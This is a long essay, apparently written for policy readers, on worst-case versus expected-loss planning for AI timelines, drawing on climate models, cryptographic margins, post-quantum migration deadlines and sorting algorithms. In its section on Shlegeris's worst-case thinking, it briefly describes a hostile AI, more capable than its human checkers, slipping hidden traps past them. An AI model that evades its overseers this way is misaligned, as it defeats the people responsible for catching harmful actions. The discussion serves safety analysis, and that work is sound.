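The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to maximin in 1975, in a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi imagined someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an offer of an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the new job means flying there, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. Death is the worst possible outcome, so under maximin the person should keep the bad job. By the same reasoning, nobody would ever cross a street. Harsanyi thought people should instead maximise expected utility, using subjective probabilities when they have nothing better.

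The same problem would appear if the middle plan lost 51 units under fast progress instead of 70. Maximin would still favor the fast-case plan, whose worst loss is 50. The government would lose one unit less in the least likely future, but 20 or 22 units more in the others. Maximin allows this bad trade because it never compares the sizes of gains and losses across futures.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used maximin for choosing the basic principles of a society, not for deciding whether to fly. He described three features of a situation that would make the rule reasonable: the chooser has good reason to discount estimates of probability, the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the alternatives have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. The choice to fly to Chicago lacks at least the first two, because airlines' safety records are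 well known and the better job matters a great deal.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, argued in 2006 that these conditions identify a defensible core of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats before the evidence is complete. He added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which stops people from using the principle against any danger they can imagine. He thought climate change plausibly met the conditions.

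AI planning meets some of these conditions. Probabilities for AI timelines are certainly insecure. Whether the alternatives are unacceptable depends on what the numbers stand for. A loss of 50 might be a deep recession, and a loss of 70 the end of self-government. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because the fast-case plan guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 50, while the middle plan could reduce it to 10 or 8. A government that cares about schools and hospitals won't regard a difference of 40 units as trivial.

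Larger stakes don't necessarily strengthen the case for maximin either. When the fast column is ten times as large, the fast-case plan can still lose 500 units, so it no longer guarantees a tolerable minimum. Rawls's argument works best when the cautious option is safe. An emergency programme that makes a near-certain catastrophe somewhat less likely may be well worth funding, but the case for it rests on the harm it prevents on average.

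Gardiner's version is still useful when a government can secure an acceptable minimum and knows almost nothing about the odds. Even then, a planner who minimizes expected loss might well choose the same plan. If outcomes below the minimum are dreadful and gains above it hardly matter, the losses in the table should already reflect that, and the plan that guarantees the minimum will do well at most probabilities.

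### How regret depends on the list of plans

Under minimax regret, Harsanyi's traveller also stays in New York, because the regret from flying if the plane crashes is far larger than the regret from staying if it doesn't. The rule does avoid the bad trade-off in the altered loss table, where the middle plan's largest regret is 8 and the fast-case plan's is 30. But because it measures each plan against the best plan on the list, adding another plan, even one nobody wants, can change the choice between the others.

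With the original losses, suppose an official also proposes a crash programme in which the government takes over most of the technology industry. The programme loses only 20 units under fast progress but 90 in each of the other futures. Its largest regret is 90, so the government would reject it under minimax regret, as it would under expected loss or maximin. But adding the programme to the options lowers the best achievable loss under fast progress from 50 to 20, which raises the middle plan's regret there from 20 to 50. The fast-case plan's largest regret remains 30, so a government using minimax regret would switch from the middle plan to the fast-case plan, even though it rejects the programme that caused the switch.

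This is partly defensible, because if the crash programme is feasible, the middle plan forgoes more than the government thought and the earlier regrets were too low. But feasibility is often unclear, and an official who wants the emergency programme has a reason to keep extreme proposals on the list. Expected loss doesn't have this weakness because each plan's score depends only on its own results. A government that uses minimax regret should therefore decide which plans are feasible before it calculates anything, and check whether dropping a rejected plan changes the answer.

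Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied minimax regret to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They wanted to know how fast the world should cut emissions when experts disagree about which model of the climate and the economy is right. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes feasible, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the path of CO2 cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then ran all 100 paths through all 100 models and recorded the regrets.

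The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero CO2 emissions in 2050. Warming on this path peaks at 2.2°C on average and at no more than 2.6°C in any model, whereas some other combinations of path and model reach 5°C. If all the models have equal probability, the path with the highest expected welfare reaches zero nearly thirty years later.

Rennels and colleagues say the minimax-regret path is urgent because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes caused, on average, about four times as much regret as a shortfall of the same size, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets arose in models where warming permanently slows economic growth, so that damage accumulates from year to year.

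Another of the study's results casts doubt on whether switching from expected welfare to regret brings the date forward by thirty years. The path with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. But if every model has equal weight, that path must also have the highest average welfare. A path's regret in each model is the best achievable welfare minus the path's own welfare, and the best achievable welfare is a fixed number, so ranking paths by lowest average regret gives the same order as ranking them by highest average welfare.

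An expected-welfare planner who had to choose from the same 100 paths would therefore also have picked 2050. The later date appears only because the researchers let that planner design a new path, while the minimax-regret planner had to choose from the list. Some, perhaps most, of the thirty-year gap may come from this difference in options. To find out, someone would have to let the minimax-regret planner design a path too.

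The study is still good evidence that the costlier error can largely determine the decision under a regret rule. It is weaker evidence about how a government should act as it learns, because the paths are fixed at the start. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they left out climate tipping points and had few estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. Fixed paths would be a much more serious limitation for AI, where forecasts changed direction twice in one year.

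### Are the probabilities invented?

Defenders of maximin and minimax regret can question the basis for Harsanyi's probabilities. Without a record of similar cases, the advisers' 10% might be little more than a guess, and an expected loss calculated from it would be no better founded. Manski calls exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude" and recommends that planners who find no probability distribution credible use rules that don't require one.

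The objection has force, but doing without probabilities is hard. The principle of insufficient reason gives every future the same probability when there is no reason to think any of them likelier. The resulting choice depends on how finely the futures are divided, as it also did when the government bounded its worst case by probability. With a probability of a third for each column, the expected losses are about 47, 29 and 37, and the government picks the middle plan. If an official splits fast progress into three versions, each of the five futures gets a probability of a fifth. The expected losses of the middle and fast-case plans become about 46 and 42, and the government switches to the fast-case plan, the emergency programme.

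Hurwicz wanted rules that avoid this problem, and found that they have to ignore almost everything in the table. His proof, in the simplified version that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives, starts from four conditions that all sound harmless:

- The planner's preferences are consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
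- A plan that does at least as well in every future is at least as good, and a plan that does better in every future is better.
- It makes no difference which future has which loss.
- If neither of two plans distinguishes between two futures, merging those futures doesn't change which plan is better.

Suppose Plan A loses 100 units under fast or middling progress and nothing under slow progress, while Plan B loses 100 only under slow progress. Each plan has the same loss under fast progress as under middling progress, so the planner can merge those two futures into "not slow". Each plan then loses 100 in one of two futures, and the third condition makes them equally good. But Plan B is also as good as a Plan C that loses 100 only under fast progress, since it makes no difference which future has the loss. Plan A, which fails in two of the original futures, is therefore no worse than Plan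 C, which fails in one.

Waiting, with losses of 100, 40 and 0, lies between those two plans and must be as good as both, so the loss of 40 makes no difference. The same argument works for any plan, so only the best and worst results can count. The planner may also insist that a plan is better when it does better in one future and no worse in the others. This seems hardly more demanding, but adding it makes the conditions inconsistent. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has presented this result as an impossibility theorem.

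Other conditions lead to other rules. In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin characterises both the principle of insufficient reason and a refined version of maximin in this way. A planner can use such theorems to see what each rule assumes, but not to tell which assumptions are right. Relatedly, Nehring (2016) regards theorems like Gilboa and Schmeidler's as compact redescriptions of a pattern of behaviour, not as explanations of it.

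AI planning should reject the condition that makes futures interchangeable. It would require the government to give a disaster under fast progress the same weight as the same disaster under slow progress, even though all its advisers think slow progress is likelier. The government's rough judgement, such as "less likely than not, but more than one in fifty", may be poorly founded, but it is still information, and maximin and Hurwicz's rule ignore it.

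A rough judgement is also often enough. With the original losses, the government only needs to know whether the chance of fast progress is above or below 51%, and Ord and Kokotajlo agree that it is below. With the fast column multiplied by ten, the threshold is 9.5%, which is very close to Ord's figure. The objection about invented probabilities matters in this case, and the government should hesitate to base its decision on a one-unit difference in expected loss.

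### Which futures belong in the table

All of these rules take the list of possible futures as given. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that drawing up this list is the part of a decision that requires intelligence, because a calculator can do the rest. A planner can be overconfident and leave out futures without good reason, or include futures that they know enough to rule out.

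Their main subject, missing data, shows how much a list can depend on assumptions. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If pollsters assume that nonrespondents have the same preferences, the estimate for the whole population is 54.4%. If they assume nothing about nonrespondents, his support could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would hardly narrow this range. Only a different kind of data or a believable assumption about nonrespondents would narrow it much.

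Dominitz and Manski conclude that the current approach to machine learning shows no sign of making AI better than people at finding such assumptions. In the published research they examined, machine-learning specialists mostly fill in missing values by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, as many statisticians do. Some specialists hope that recording more variables about each case will make the assumption true, but Dominitz and Manski see no general reason why it should.

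This conclusion is narrower than the title might suggest. The paper includes no tests of AI systems, and a survey of how researchers handle missing data is weak evidence about what a future system could work out for itself. The paper accepts that AI may one day find an approach that people can't currently imagine. It gives no date for superintelligence, no probability of fast progress and no advice on how much to prepare, so anyone who cites it as a reason to expect slow progress is adding their own forecast. It describes expected welfare, maximin and minimax regret as reasonable criteria with no clear way to choose among them.

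Their warning about the list applies to the government's table, though. If officials remove the fast column because they find it far-fetched, the fast-case plan loses 30 units in each remaining future, while the middle plan loses 10 and 8. The middle plan then dominates it, so they would drop the emergency programme before applying any decision rule. If they instead add a future in which every plan loses 1,000 units, maximin rates all three plans equally. Minimax regret still picks the middle plan, and so does expected loss unless the new future is certain.

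## What cryptography shows about planning for the worst

Cryptographers routinely plan for the worst. They design a cipher as if a clever, well-funded opponent will attack it, even though most of the messages it protects would not interest an attacker. Some writers on AI safety recommend the same approach, and a government that fears fast progress might reasonably want to copy it. Whether it should do so depends on why the approach works for ciphers and what drawbacks it has there.

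### An attacker who knows the system

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best known is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it, so that only the key has to be secret. The rule assumes the worst for practical reasons. Soldiers lose equipment, clerks change sides, and engineers can take a captured machine apart. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if its security depends on a secret design, it has to replace every machine once the design leaks. An open design also lets friendly experts look for flaws before an enemy finds them.

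Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the design, but they can't assume that the attacker can do everything, because no cipher protects a message from someone reading over the sender's shoulder. They therefore write down a threat model, which states what they assume an attacker knows, wants and can do. The threat model limits the worst case they plan for, as the limits in the government's fast case do.

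In one common threat model, the attacker can have the defender encrypt any messages the attacker chooses, all under the same unknown key, and see the results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) chosen messages, more than any real attacker could collect, and Anthropic calls it completely impractical.

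Cryptographers study such attacks anyway because they give a sense of how far a cipher is from failing. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds. This attack works only on a weakened version with seven, which leaves a security margin of three rounds.

### What a margin costs

With a sound cipher, an attacker can do little better than try the keys one at a time. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose an attacker owns a billion machines that each test a trillion keys a second, which makes 10²¹ keys a second in all. On average the right key turns up halfway through the search:

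(3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 2) ÷ 10²¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 5.4 billion years

That is longer than the Earth has existed. The same machines would find an 80-bit key in about ten minutes.

The margin also protects against surprisingly fast progress in computing. If the attacker's speed doubled every year, it would still take 32 years to bring the search down to about a year. A designer who found that too risky could choose a 256-bit key. AES runs 14 rounds with that key instead of ten, so the defender does roughly 40% more work, while the attacker has 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to try. The designer doesn't need a good forecast of computing speed, because preparing for the most alarming forecast is almost as easy as preparing for a moderate one.

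Even quantum computers, which exploit quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, would change this only a little. A quantum search needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, but *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) points out that an attack on AES-128 would still need about 2⁶⁴ evaluations of the cipher, one after another. At a millionth of a second each, they would take nearly 600,000 years. Using a million machines would make the search only a thousand times faster.

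These figures assume that nobody finds a better attack, and no one has proved that none exists. Even a proof that the underlying problem is hard in its worst instances would not show that a cipher is secure, because a cipher has to be hard to break under almost every key. Confidence in a cipher comes mostly from years of failed attempts to break it, so cryptographers also have to decide what to do when an attempt partly succeeds.

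### Two late replacements and an unused spare

They have faced that decision several times with hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software that signs a document usually signs only its fingerprint. An attacker who can construct a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can get a signature on a harmless file and attach it to a harmful one.

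The hash function MD5 dates from 1992. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its central component and advised against using it for signatures. In 2004 a team led by Wang Xiaoyun found collisions in the whole function. Some of the companies that vouch for the identity of websites kept using MD5, and in 2008 researchers with about 200 PlayStation consoles forged a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure site. In 2012, 16 years after Dobbertin's warning, investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft product.

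SHA-1, which the American standards agency NIST published in 1995, was also broken, but more slowly. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues showed that finding a collision would take about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of the intended 2⁸⁰, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many for anyone to try. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2013, but the main web browsers did not reject it until early 2017, twelve years after Wang's result. This was just in time, because Google and a Dutch research institute published a real collision that February. NIST has given the remaining users until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1.

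The attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 also made cryptographers nervous about SHA-2, a newer family with a similar structure. In 2007 NIST opened a public competition for a replacement built on different principles. NIST received 64 entries, chose a winner in 2012 and published it as SHA-3 in 2015. No one has broken SHA-2, and most systems still use it.

SHA-2 did not fail, so its backup, SHA-3, turned out to be unnecessary. But Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains that a replacement for broken cryptography generally takes years to develop, and that without one there is no quick fix. The SHA-3 competition took eight years. If SHA-2 had failed in 2010 and NIST had only then started looking for a successor, everyone who relied on SHA-2 would have had a long and dangerous wait.

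The backup was also cheap because NIST developed SHA-3 without requiring anyone to adopt it. A few hundred specialists did the work, and millions of organisations did not have to change their systems. A similar approach may be possible with AI, since a government can draft emergency laws or design secure data centres long before it enforces the laws or pays for the buildings.

### Preparing for a machine that nobody has built

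The move to post-quantum cryptography is closer to the government's problem, because it is expensive and tied to an uncertain date. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret key and check each other's signatures. Most of it relies on the difficulty of one of two mathematical problems, either factoring very large numbers, as in the RSA system, or a problem about elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve such problems efficiently. Nobody has yet built one large enough, but a spy can record encrypted traffic today and read it once such a computer exists.

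Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems needing long-term confidentiality would have to migrate especially early. The usual test for how early is Mosca's inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration will take, and z is the number of years until a capable machine exists. If the inequality holds, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

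Suppose a health service must keep its records secret for 25 years, needs ten years to migrate, and expects a capable machine in 15 years. Since 25 + 10 is more than 15, it is already late. Records it sends today will lose their last ten years of secrecy, and records it sends just before it finishes migrating, ten years from now, will lose their last twenty. To avoid any loss, it would have had to start twenty years ago. Starting now still helps, because each year of delay adds another year's worth of badly protected records. A payment company with the same migration time and expected date, but whose secrets expire after a year, could wait four years before starting, because 1 + 10 is four less than 15.

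An expected-loss planner can use the inequality as easily as a worst-case planner can, by assigning probabilities to the date z instead of assuming the earliest one imaginable. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone could break 2048-bit RSA by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. An organisation whose x and y then added up to 11 years had about a one-in-seven chance of exposure, and one with a total of 16 years had about a one-in-two chance. Each could weigh that chance against the cost of moving.

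### A target that moves towards the machine

Forecasts of z depend partly on how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, an attack needs. Estimates of that number have fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, lowered the estimate to less than a million under the same hardware assumptions, mostly through better arithmetic and denser storage of idle qubits.

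Gidney saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions, but within about a year other researchers had changed them. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) is about machines that use single atoms as qubits, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) is about a design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues kept to conventional hardware and still cut the previous estimate for elliptic curves nearly twentyfold in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026).

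| Estimate | What it breaks | Qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 2048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | 2048-bit RSA | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | 10 days |
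| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 2048-bit RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The atomic machine would run about a thousand times more slowly per step than the one in Gidney's estimate, and a cat qubit is a different device from an ordinary superconducting one. None of the estimates gives a date, because each describes a machine that hasn't been built. But they show how a forecaster who tracked only the hardware could be surprised, because the machines are growing while the size they need to reach is shrinking. AI forecasters have a similar problem when they count chips and overlook better algorithms.

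Babbush and colleagues thought their result was too dangerous to publish in full, so they released a proof that lets others check their estimate without learning how the attack works. An independent team published a comparable construction in June, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, so the secrecy gained about three months. That fits Kerckhoffs's view of secret designs and is discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow AI by keeping methods secret.

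### Deadlines without a forecast

Gidney supports phasing out the vulnerable systems from 2030, although he does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break them by then. He prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow". This sums up the case for worst-case planning well, and governments have largely adopted this reasoning.

In October 2026 NIST published its final timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable public-key methods, which it will deprecate after 2030 and disallow after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that data owners may keep using a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk, but may not use a disallowed one for the stated purpose. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, gives the most sensitive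 federal systems less time, requiring them to use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

Keys come before signatures because of x in Mosca's inequality, the length of time that data must stay secure. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* explains that a forger needs a working quantum computer on the day of the forgery, while a spy can record a conversation now and wait for a computer that can decrypt it. For signatures, x is therefore usually close to zero. The same comparison of official calendars gives 2030 as the European Union's date for high-risk uses and 2031 as Britain's for its highest priorities, with 2035 as the later date in both.

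These dates may still be too late. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* quotes Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, who calls the 2031 deadline "way too late" because spies are already collecting traffic. Agencies may also fail to meet the dates. Earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at that pace this transition would finish between 2034 and 2044. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that NIST admits the new deadlines "leave little margin", and that government auditors found in October that agencies had not prepared adequately. For example, agencies had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

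Moving early is also risky because the replacements are new. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* recounts that one candidate, SIKE, reached the late stages of NIST's process before two researchers in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes. Another, the signature scheme HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours of work. Anthropic says the attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The company was reporting on its own product, but it released code that outsiders can run. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers have withdrawn the scheme.

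An organisation that had rushed to adopt SIKE would have swapped a distant danger for an immediate one. NIST addresses this risk by allowing hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. AI planners have the same reason to be careful about replacing a working institution with an untested emergency body, and they could often keep both for a while.

American officials also assume the worst selectively, which a maximin planner would have no reason to do. The White House set the earliest deadlines for the most sensitive systems, and NIST gave lower-risk ones until 2035. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that ciphers like AES don't need to be replaced if they offer at least 128 bits of security.

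### Lead times for AI preparations

Mosca's inequality can be applied to AI if z is the time until a dangerous capability exists and y is the lead time between deciding on a preparation and having it work. For many preparations x is zero. Crisis staff, like digital signatures, only have to be ready by the time the threat arrives, so they will be late if the lead time is longer than the time left.

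In other cases x is large because a decision is hard to reverse. A power station's control system may stay in service for 20 years, so a weak one installed this year could still be running when AI is good enough to break into it. Nobody can recall a powerful AI model once its developer has published it. Such decisions deserve attention first, even from a government that expects slow progress.

Suppose that training crisis staff takes one year, securing the data centres takes three, and building a new regulator takes eight. (The figures are illustrative.) In the government's fast case, written in December 2026, AI that outperforms human experts arrives by December 2028. The latest possible starting dates are then:

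| Preparation | Lead time | Latest start if AI arrives in December 2028 | Latest start if AI arrives in December 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis staff | 1 year | December 2027 | December 2045 |
| Secure data centres | 3 years | December 2025 | December 2043 |
| New regulator | 8 years | December 2020 | December 2038 |

In the fast case, six months' warning would be too short even to train crisis staff. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that sets off a larger measure. Waiting for a trigger can replace starting early only if the trigger comes soon enough to complete the measure before it is needed.

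The comparison with encryption fails for the data centres. The health service that is twenty years late should still migrate, because each new record is worth protecting. But in the fast case a hostile state steals an AI system within three months, so securing the data centres by December 2029 would be too late to stop it. The government should look for a cruder measure that works within two years, such as moving its most valuable systems to the few sites that already have good protection. Preparing for the worst case may therefore mean choosing different measures, some of which would be poor value if progress turned out to be slow.

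The inequality gives the date by which a government must start preparing to be ready in time, but it also leaves out whether the preparation is worth the money. And z is harder to define for AI. Everyone would agree on whether a machine had factored a 2048-bit number, but forecasters often mean different things by AGI.

Planners can do more about y than about when AI arrives, which they may not be able to influence. They can list which systems need protection, draft contracts and settle who is in charge. Each of these steps shortens the lead time for later work. Listing the systems is the cheapest part, but some federal agencies have put it off and still can't identify all their vulnerable systems.

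### Why assume the worst?

Cryptographers have good reasons for assuming the worst, but those reasons may not apply to the pace of AI. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists several reasons for assuming the worst that people often confuse with one another. Some are reasons to believe things will go badly, while others are reasons to work on the bad cases even if they are unlikely.

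The reason to plan for the worst that is most specific to security is that an adversary is trying to make the system fail. Suppose one input in a billion causes a failure. Users may never see it if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who can search for the bad input can make the system fail as soon as they find it. Shlegeris gives the example of ten clever people who check an AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. If the AI is hostile and more capable than they are, it will probably find something they miss. Anyone who dismisses such a failure as far-fetched has to show that there is no adversary or that an adversary couldn't find the flaw.

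Cryptographers assume the worst case because an adversary will look for it. No adversary sets the pace of AI progress, and a government's lack of preparation doesn't make chips improve faster. The cryptographers' argument therefore gives no reason to assume that AI will arrive on the worst possible date, and the date remains a question of probability.

Many of the people who might misuse AI are adversaries, though. A hostile state can choose to steal from the weakest data centre during an election. The government should treat the two kinds of danger in its fast case differently. It should ask forecasters how likely arrival by 2028 is, but when it considers what a thief would do after that, it should assume the thief will look for the weakest point.

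Competition falls somewhere between the two. If investors and customers reward whichever company moves fastest, the companies at the frontier will tend to be those that paused least often. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than a survey of most developers' preferences might suggest. It doesn't make the earliest date certain, because the companies are competing with one another, not trying to catch the government unprepared.

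Bad outcomes may also be likely without an adversary, because most of the possibilities are bad. Shlegeris argues that training an AI model does not select for dangerous models, so if half of the models it might find are safe, there is about a 50% chance of getting a safe one. He admits to having confused this situation with an adversarial one himself. A critic who thinks the danger is exaggerated is then disputing how common the bad outcomes are, which only evidence can settle. The same is true of AI timelines. If most of the probability were on the next two years, an ordinary expected-loss calculation would lead the government to prepare for them.

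A researcher can assume the worst without believing it, because a solution to the hardest version of a problem may solve the easier versions too. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this was usually false, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. AI safety researchers similarly look for methods that don't depend on tools for reading a model's internal workings, in case those tools are never developed.

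A government plan designed for the worst case often works less well in easier cases, which undermines what is probably the most tempting argument for an emergency programme. In the worked example, the emergency programme does worse than the middle plan under both middling and slow progress. Some parts of it would still help, such as better security in data centres, which is useful whether AI arrives in two years or in twenty. A crisis staff would not be useful if there were no crisis for two decades.

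Another reason to work on bad cases is that effort may achieve more there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety work accumulates. A small amount of extra work then raises the chance of success, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when the odds are even as when success or failure is almost certain.

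People who think disaster is unlikely should then concentrate on situations worse than they expect, while those who think it likely should concentrate on situations better than they expect. The argument can therefore favour planning for the hopeful case. Preparing for a two-year timeline, however frightening, is a poor use of money if no available measure would help.

Finally, many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial risk. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join an AI's data labelers and corrupt its training data, but he can imagine perhaps a hundred equally plausible mishaps. If each had an independent 1% chance, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. It can therefore be worth fixing each such problem even if it is unlikely to happen.

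This bears most directly on the government's own plans. A programme with a three-year lead time needs a budget, a site, trained staff and working equipment, and a delay to any of them can delay the whole programme. Shlegeris also mentions the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own projects. Given how long MD5 and SHA-1 remained in use, the evidence for pessimism about lead times is better than the evidence for pessimism about when AI will arrive.

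### When the margin is expensive

Even where there is a real adversary, cryptographers don't add every possible safety margin. Using longer AES keys is an easy choice because it requires only 40% more rounds. Strengthening HAWK was a harder choice. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that its designers could in theory have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so the larger version would have had little reason to exist.

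Cryptocurrencies face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that post-quantum signatures need substantially more resources than elliptic-curve ones. Bitcoin users have split before over proposals that made the network more demanding to run. But a thief who forges one signature can take money that nobody can recover. Babbush and colleagues want these communities to begin migrating at once, and they recommend simpler protections in the meantime, such as not reusing public keys.

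Many AI preparations are more like the Bitcoin migration than a longer AES key. In the worked example, the emergency programme costs 22 units more than the middle plan if progress is slow, and part of that cost is the value of the work that schools, hospitals and universities would have done with the money. A government can plan for the worst, as cryptographers do, without much calculation when it writes an inventory or requires stronger passwords. Before it buys the full programme, it needs to estimate what each mistake would cost.

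## What complexity theory shows about guarantees and typical cases

Computer scientists often judge programs by their worst case even when, unlike in cryptography, there is no attacker to plan for. No adversary controls the pace of AI either, so complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need, can help a government decide whether a worst-case standard is useful there.

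### Timing a program

Insertion sort resembles the way many people sort a hand of cards. It takes each item in turn and moves it left past any larger items. If a list of 1,000 names is already in order, this takes 999 comparisons. If the list is in reverse order, every name has to pass all the earlier ones, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 999 = 499,500 comparisons. A shuffled list takes about 250,000.

The worst-case running time is the longest time over all inputs of a given size. The average-case running time is the expected time when inputs follow a stated probability distribution. If C(x) is the cost of running the program on input x, and p(x) is the probability of that input, then for inputs of size n:

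W(n) = the largest C(x) over all x

A(n) = Σ p(x) × C(x), summed over all x

These are the calculations behind maximin and expected loss, applied to programs instead of plans.

Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than about 9,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 names. Insertion sort can need about 55 times as many. But if the names are already in order, insertion sort is faster, because merge sort still makes about 5,000 comparisons. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, uses these two methods to show why algorithms are hard to rank. Almost any algorithm beats almost any other on some inputs, so ranking them requires deciding which inputs matter.

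### What a worst-case guarantee is good for

A worst-case guarantee is useful to people who don't know what inputs to expect. Roughgarden gives the example of a programming language's default sorting routine. Its designers can't know what lists people will sort, but a good worst-case guarantee holds for all of them.

The guarantee also holds when the algorithm becomes part of a larger program. If a payroll program uses merge sort on 1,000 lists of 1,000 names, the sorting takes at most about nine million comparisons, whatever else the program does. An average-case figure is less dependable because an earlier step may change the inputs. If the program first reverses lists that were nearly in alphabetical order, insertion sort needs almost 500,000 comparisons for each list, about twice its average for shuffled lists.

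Public services depend on one another in a similar way. If crisis staff can reach any data centre within a day under all conditions, hospitals and power companies can base their plans on that. A promise to arrive within a day on average is less useful, because the staff are most likely to be late in a large emergency, when everyone needs them at once.

But a worst-case figure predicts ordinary performance only when performance varies little between inputs. It can also be the same for good and bad methods. A computer keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and when the cache is full it must discard something. Discarding whatever has gone unused for longest works well, because programs tend to reuse what they have just used. Yet every deterministic rule for choosing what to discard has some sequence of requests in which the cache never holds the item needed, so all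 these rules are equally bad in the worst case. Maximin had the same problem when officials added a future in which every plan lost 1,000 units.

Roughgarden compares worst-case analysis to Murphy's law because it assumes that the input will be whichever one most harms the chosen algorithm. He calls this way of thinking "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security.

### The simplex method

Linear programming is the best-known case in which worst-case analysis misleads. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials. Each limit rules out some production plans, and the remaining plans form a many-sided shape with a best plan at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step until no neighbouring corner is better.

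In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found problems that make this walk extremely long. With two variables, a problem of this kind is to make y as large as possible subject to:

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4

The shape has four corners, where y is 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. An edge connects the lowest corner to the highest, but one version of the method, which changes x whenever that helps, visits all four. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ corners, and a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 36 years to visit them all.

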